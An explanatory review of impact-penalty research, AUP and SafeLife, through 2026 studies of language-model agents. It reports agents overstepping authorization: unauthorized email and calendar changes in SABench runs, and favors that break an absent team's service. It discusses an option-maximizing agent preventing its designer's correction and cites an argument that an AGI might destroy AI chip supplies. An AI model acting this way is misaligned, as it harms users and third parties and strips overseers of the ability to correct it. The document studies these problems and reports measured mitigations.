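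They tested the idea in small gridworlds. The first column below shows how many times per episode the agent interfered with the sushi, and the others show the number of side effects per episode. In the two coin levels, an agent collecting coins can save time by pushing boxes into positions it can't retrieve them from. "Exact" agents computed the value of each future task separately, while "learned" agents used one network for all of them.

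| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

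The exact version with a reference agent behaved perfectly wherever it could run, but even a level with three boxes and three coins was too large for it. The learned version could run on that level and removed about two-thirds of the side effects. As in SafeLife, the hard part was estimating the values. Using every state as a possible target also assumes that all states matter equally, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest that human feedback could provide a better distribution of targets.

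### A designer who reveals the goal later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general answer to which goals to use. It describes a game in which a designer knows the true reward function and the agent knows only how likely each candidate is. At a later time t, the designer reveals the true function, and the agent then pursues it as well as possible. Until then, the agent has to decide how to act.

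Their main theorem is that the best policy balances two things: the reward the agent collects before the reveal, averaged over all candidate goals, and its average ability to achieve those goals at the moment of the reveal. Apart from a constant factor, the agent should maximize the expected value of

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) R̄(s_(t−1)) + γ^t V̄(s_t),

where R̄ is the average reward over the candidates and V̄ is the average attainable utility, both weighted by how likely each candidate is.

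If the reveal has the same probability p at every step, the problem simplifies further, and the agent can act as though its reward in each state were (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s), with future rewards discounted by (1 − p)γ per step. Keeping options open then matters a great deal when a correction is likely to come soon. Suppose p = 0.1, γ = 0.996 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Attainable utility can be as high as 250, so damage that lowers average attainable utility by 10 reduces this reward by 1 per step, more than the 0.9 that immediate reward can contribute.

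This implies that auxiliary goals should be goals the designer might turn out to have, weighted by their probability. A goal that nobody could want helps only to the extent that it correlates with plausible ones. It also implies that adding goals should not hurt, because a larger random sample gives a better estimate of V̄. If extra goals make an agent worse, the cause must be how it learns or uses them. The theory also gives the penalty weight a meaning. In one version of the result, the penalty is p / (1 − p) times the agent's average loss of attainable utility compared with doing nothing throughout. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to a correction after about 11 steps on average.

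Turner and colleagues say that they do not derive AUP from this game. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, whereas an agent in the game benefits from every gain in ability. The game also fixes the timing of the reveal in advance, so the agent can't prevent the designer from correcting it. They acknowledge that in a real environment, an agent that maximizes its own abilities might prevent this correction. Designers who cannot state the true reward function may also find it hard to state the probabilities of all the candidate reward functions.

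To check whether AUP does well by this standard anyway, the researchers tested it in two of the original gridworlds. The AUP agent used 20 random auxiliary goals, and the designer revealed the true goal at step 10. They compared its score with that of an agent trained only on the task reward.

| True goal revealed at step 10 | AUP's advantage in Options (crate) | AUP's advantage in Damage (pacing human) |
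|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random goals, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random goals, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that goal | −2 | −20 |

The advantages of 472 and 495 are large because a side effect subtracts 2 on every later step, which adds up to about 500 after discounting. AUP also lost very little when the true goal was the opposite one, so it had kept both options open. The results for random goals were less favorable. In Damage, AUP did better on only about half of them, and the researchers did not know why. Bumping into the human may make little difference to most random goals. If so, random goals are a poor guide to what people care about in that environment.

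Removing the absolute value from the penalty left the agent's behavior exactly the same, which is difficult to reconcile with the usual account of AUP. As printed, the altered formula rewards the agent for losing attainable utility, so it should have encouraged the agent to corner the crate. The paper does not explain why it didn't.

### Counting only losses, and whose losses

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, returned to random goals but penalized only losses. Their agent generates many random reward functions and learns a Q-function for each from its ordinary experience. The penalty for an action is the average, across these functions, of any attainable utility lost compared with doing nothing. They tested the agent in small gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child.

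In a level with an empty vat on the shortest path, an agent with no penalty left about 4% of vats intact, and the loss penalty raised this to 99.5%. In a harder layout with several vats, the share rose only from 50% to 67%. When someone was trapped inside the vat in the simple level, the penalized agent still left the vat intact, rescuing the person in only 0.3% of episodes. The penalty discouraged smashing the vat because doing so reduced the agent's own options, and it didn't include the trapped person's options.

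Tong and colleagues therefore added a second term, which evaluates the same random Q-functions from the other person's position and rewards the agent for improving what could be achieved from there. With both terms, the agent rescued the person 99.8% of the time and still spared the empty vats in the simple level. The method requires the other person's location and assumes that they could act much as the agent can, but it doesn't require information about what they want.

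These levels are only seven squares by five, and random rewards of this kind become unlearnable in a large environment. The learning rule also never lowers an estimate once the agent has seen a better outcome. This works when an action always has the same result, but on a board with random events the agent would treat one lucky outcome as always achievable.

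## Side-effect research after SafeLife, 2020 to 2026

AUP handled SafeLife's size by replacing random goals with the output of an encoder. Two other groups tried to limit side effects in complex environments without auxiliary goals.

### A second agent for safety

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained two agents side by side in SafeLife. The task agent learns the task with PPO. The safe agent gets no task reward and learns only to avoid side effects. The task agent then trains to minimize

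PPO loss + β × (distance between the two agents' action probabilities),

where the PPO loss is what PPO would minimize anyway. If the safe agent rarely walks into a pattern, a task agent that often does so pays for the difference, and β sets the price.

The safe agent does not depend on the task, so it can be reused. Miret and colleagues trained one on static boards where the task was to remove cells, froze it, and used it to restrain an agent that was building patterns on boards that changed by themselves. They also tried the opposite combination. The reused safe agents worked about as well as newly trained ones, although the building agents took longer to finish.

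Miret and colleagues compared SARL with an agent whose reward was reduced directly by SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect signal. The two did about equally well on static boards. When the task was to remove cells from a changing board, the directly penalized agent caused little damage but never learned the task, while the SARL agents learned it. All agents were tested on 100 levels they had not trained on, a harder test than the one behind AUP's main results. However, the researchers reported the policies with the shortest episodes on those same levels, which makes the episode lengths look better than they should.

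SARL needs a ready-made measure of damage to train its safe agent, while AUP tries to do without one. Miret and colleagues consider the two methods complementary because the safe agent could learn from any such measure. AUP's penalty might work as that measure, but they did not try this or compare SARL with AUP.

### Learning what can be undone

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses the order in which an agent observes things to estimate whether an action is reversible. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always whole first and broken afterwards, whereas a ball bounces back, so it is at table height about as often after being on the floor as before. If a network can confidently tell which of two observations came first, something irreversible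 probably happened between them.

The network trains without rewards or labels on shuffled pairs of observations from the agent's experience, taken no more than a fixed number of steps apart. Given the states before and after an action, an ideal network would estimate how often the old state comes after the new one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least half the probability that the agent, following its current policy, returns to the old state. An estimate near zero means that the agent is unlikely to return under that policy.

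A different policy might still be able to return. To cover this case, the researchers assume that the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state. An action that some policy can undo within K steps then scores at least ρ^K / 2. With ρ = 0.1, this minimum is 0.005 for an action that takes two steps to undo. For one that takes 17 steps, the minimum is practically zero, so the theorem no longer separates that action from an irreversible one. The researchers show such a case in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where a box against a wall takes at least 17 moves to put back.

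One way to use the estimates is to penalize actions that look irreversible, which still lets the agent take them when they are worth it. With this penalty, an agent solved virtually all of 1,000 Sokoban levels, although about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push. Another way is to use a filter that rejects such actions and makes the agent choose again. In a level where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with this filter learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass during training, though it learned more slowly. AUP offers no such protection during learning. But the filter had learned from the recorded steps of a random agent, which presumably spoiled some grass.

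*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method's fixed time window, which can miss long routes to undoing an action. It also criticizes the use of one threshold for all situations, which has to be retuned for each environment. The method also lacks AUP's comparison with doing nothing. On a SafeLife board with spawners, new cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, so many harmless actions might look irreversible. And because the network estimates only the order of events, breaking one vase can look as bad as breaking a hundred, a weakness that relative reachability was designed to fix.

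### Objections to the baseline

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) examined AUP, relative reachability and the future-task method in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. All three methods compare the agent's behavior with a baseline, measure the difference, and weigh it against the task reward. Lindner and colleagues found problems with each of these steps.

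Like Krakovna and colleagues, they object that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is when the agent is driving a car. They add that comparing with a world where the agent never acted may not help, because if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving, that world contains a moving car with no driver. A designer could instead use a policy known to be safe as the baseline, but writing one takes expert knowledge and may not be possible.

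The stepwise baseline also removes the reward for useful undoing, such as when a robot opens a door on a windy day to go shopping and then closes it. If the penalty counts delayed effects, the robot is penalized for the wind's damage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not lower the penalty. Yet a baseline that rewards all undoing would also reward the robot for putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

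Lindner and colleagues argue that the robot should close the door, because opening it was a means of getting to the shop, but should leave the vase intact, because an intact vase is the result the task was meant to produce. They suggest using a map of causes and effects to protect whatever follows from completing the task. This requires such a map and a task with a clear end. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a simpler compromise, in which the agent compares a short plan as a whole with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door within that period, but not to reverse old changes that other people may have come to rely on.

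### Chaos

In a chaotic environment, a small disturbance eventually changes almost everything. Even a single step leads to a very different future from standing still, so a penalty on differences penalizes every action heavily. According to Lindner and colleagues, the agent then does nothing unless the penalty weight is very small. But a weight small enough to let the agent move may not prevent real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish damage from ordinary chaotic change. They expect the problem to grow as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

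SafeLife gives some evidence against the strongest form of this objection. In append-spawn, the task with random new cells, the AUP agent kept moving and was still restrained, probably because AUP compares expected values rather than two particular futures. A network that estimates the value of an auxiliary goal averages over whatever it can't predict, so much of the random change cancels out. Lindner and colleagues propose a related remedy. They compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaging over disturbances the agent didn't cause.

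If this explanation is right, AUP worked partly because its network predicted poorly. An agent that could predict the Game of Life many steps ahead would also predict how much each of its movements changes the board, and it might stop moving. The SafeLife results therefore do not rule out the objection for more capable agents.

Lindner and colleagues also warn that the range of useful penalty weights can be very narrow. A designer who lowers the weight step by step might go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. In SafeLife, the useful range was wide enough to find.

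Even with a good baseline and weight, an impact penalty does not distinguish harmful impacts from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. AUP can account for such differences if its auxiliary goals reflect what people value, but then someone has to specify those values, which is the work AUP was meant to avoid. Despite these problems, Lindner and colleagues call impact penalties a promising idea.

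### Three requirements for real use

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (2022), Schimpf and Fluri set out three requirements that a method should meet before real-world use. They assessed AUP by argument and ran no experiments.

- **Guarantees before first use.** AUP partly meets this requirement. Turner and colleagues have proved some results about choosing the penalty weight and about learning the Q-functions. But the agent must first explore in order to learn those Q-functions. If it explores in a simulator, what it learns may not carry over to the real world, and if it explores in the real world, it does so unprotected.
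- **Chaos and incomplete information.** AUP falls short. Its mathematics assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, although Schimpf and Fluri think it should work wherever an agent can learn a value function.
- **Drastic action when necessary.** AUP does not meet this requirement, because it cannot tell a beneficial drastic action from a harmful one and discourages both.

Schimpf and Fluri also object that AUP has to simulate future steps, which makes errors accumulate. This objection applies to the planning agent in the gridworlds but not to the SafeLife agent, which learned its Q-functions. Their criticism of unprotected exploration applies to the SafeLife agent too. The SafeLife experiment provides little evidence about how AUP works with incomplete information, because the agent could see almost the whole board.

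Their case for drastic action concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. They suggest that a well-behaved AGI might have to stop other people from building a dangerous one, perhaps by destroying the world's supply of AI chips. This is a much weaker objection to AUP for subhuman agents, the only kind Turner's 65% estimate covers, because few people would want a household robot to decide for itself that drastic action was necessary. A reader of the post suggested that the agent could stop and ask a person instead. The reply was that almost every decision rules something out, so this would work only for systems that make few decisions, and only if people could understand the plans they were approving.

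### What the penalty trains

When Turner and colleagues announced the SafeLife results in 2020, he too wrote that he was still "somewhat pessimistic" about controlling AGI with a direct penalty on impact. He later added a more basic criticism to the announcement, saying that it had mistakenly treated a reward function as a specification of the agent's goal. In his later view, reward determines how much each experience changes the network during training, and the trained agent need not be trying to obtain it.

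This doesn't change the measured SafeLife results, in which agents trained with the penalty did less damage than agents trained without it. But it weakens the theory's ability to predict what such agents will do elsewhere. The theory describes an agent that maximizes the penalized reward, but the trained SafeLife agent is a network that turns screens into actions and no longer computes a penalty. It may have learned to preserve its options in general, or only to steer around green shapes on eight familiar boards. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, although AUP's advantage was smaller with more training levels, which is some reason to doubt that the agent learned a general rule.

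### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Research in 2025 and 2026 extended the idea to language-model agents, which use a large language model to choose actions such as sending an email or editing a file. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) included a form of AUP in a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: defer to a human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do the task. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating a higher-priority one. In ordinary AUP, by contrast, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty.

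Nayebi's agent does not know the true state of the world. It has a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and after an action it has a new belief b′. The impact penalty is

(1 / k) × Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|,

where each of the k auxiliary functions uᵢ gives a state a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average score under a belief. For example, one function might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 95% to 60%, that function contributes 0.35 to the sum before division by k.

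This version needs no learned Q-functions, because it scores the next state directly instead of estimating what the agent could achieve from there. But it does not penalize damage that appears later unless one of the functions detects its early signs. Nayebi also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it is, so changes the agent did not cause could count against it.

Nayebi proves that, in a one-step game, the best policy waits for human approval, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. A second theorem limits the probability of violations over many steps when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. These mathematical results about the design depend on accurate measures of each objective. Nayebi says a suitable impact measure works for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, but agents using tools for hours will need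 richer training data.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a penalty similar in form to AUP's to language-model agents, with arbitrary scores in place of Q-functions. It did not repeat the SafeLife experiment. A single search of preprints from June 2025 onward found no new direct test of AUP in deep reinforcement learning, but it may have missed one.

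### Side effects in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) measures how often language-model agents cause side effects during ordinary office work. Its benchmark, SABench, contains 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program extracts every change the agent made and counts any not on the list, apart from minor bookkeeping, as "collateral damage." It separately checks whether the agent completed the task.

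Eleven models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes affected someone outside the organization. The rate depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Problem | Example of an unauthorized change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Forwarding one of two emails that fit the description, without asking which | 38.8% |
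| Doing too much | Answering a customer and also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
| Effects on others | Moving a meeting and sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. This figure overstates how often agents do a job properly but cause damage along the way, because ambiguous tasks have no goal to fail, so every run on them counts as a success. On the other tasks, the figure is 4.1%. Across all runs, the share with an unauthorized change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so these rates may not describe current agents.

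A policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also lowered the rate at which they met the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. AUP agents faced a similar trade-off in some SafeLife tasks.

SABench defines a side effect by what the user authorized, whereas SafeLife compares the board with what it would have been without the agent. SABench's definition requires someone to list the permitted changes for every task, but it covers harm that AUP would probably miss. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training agents to care for others, points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. For example, an assistant that sends a confidential email to the wrong client may be just as able to act as it was before.

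*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) directly tested a penalty for harm to others. In its simulated software company, one agent needs a change to another agent's file, and the reviewer who should approve it is unavailable. The file's owner often makes the change as a favor. The obvious change breaks a service run by an absent team, but a safe alternative always exists.

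Without a penalty, 43.9% of favors harmed the absent team. When agents lost points for harmful favors and received repeated feedback about harm, the figure fell to 24.1%. The agents also helped less, doing favors in 70.5% of tasks instead of 77.5%. Across the 200 tasks in each condition, harmful favors fell from 68 to 34 while safe ones rose from 87 to 107, so most of the improvement came from finding safer ways to help. But the experimenters penalized changes they already knew were harmful. The result therefore supports penalties for known harms and does not test AUP's use of unrelated goals to prevent harms that nobody has listed.
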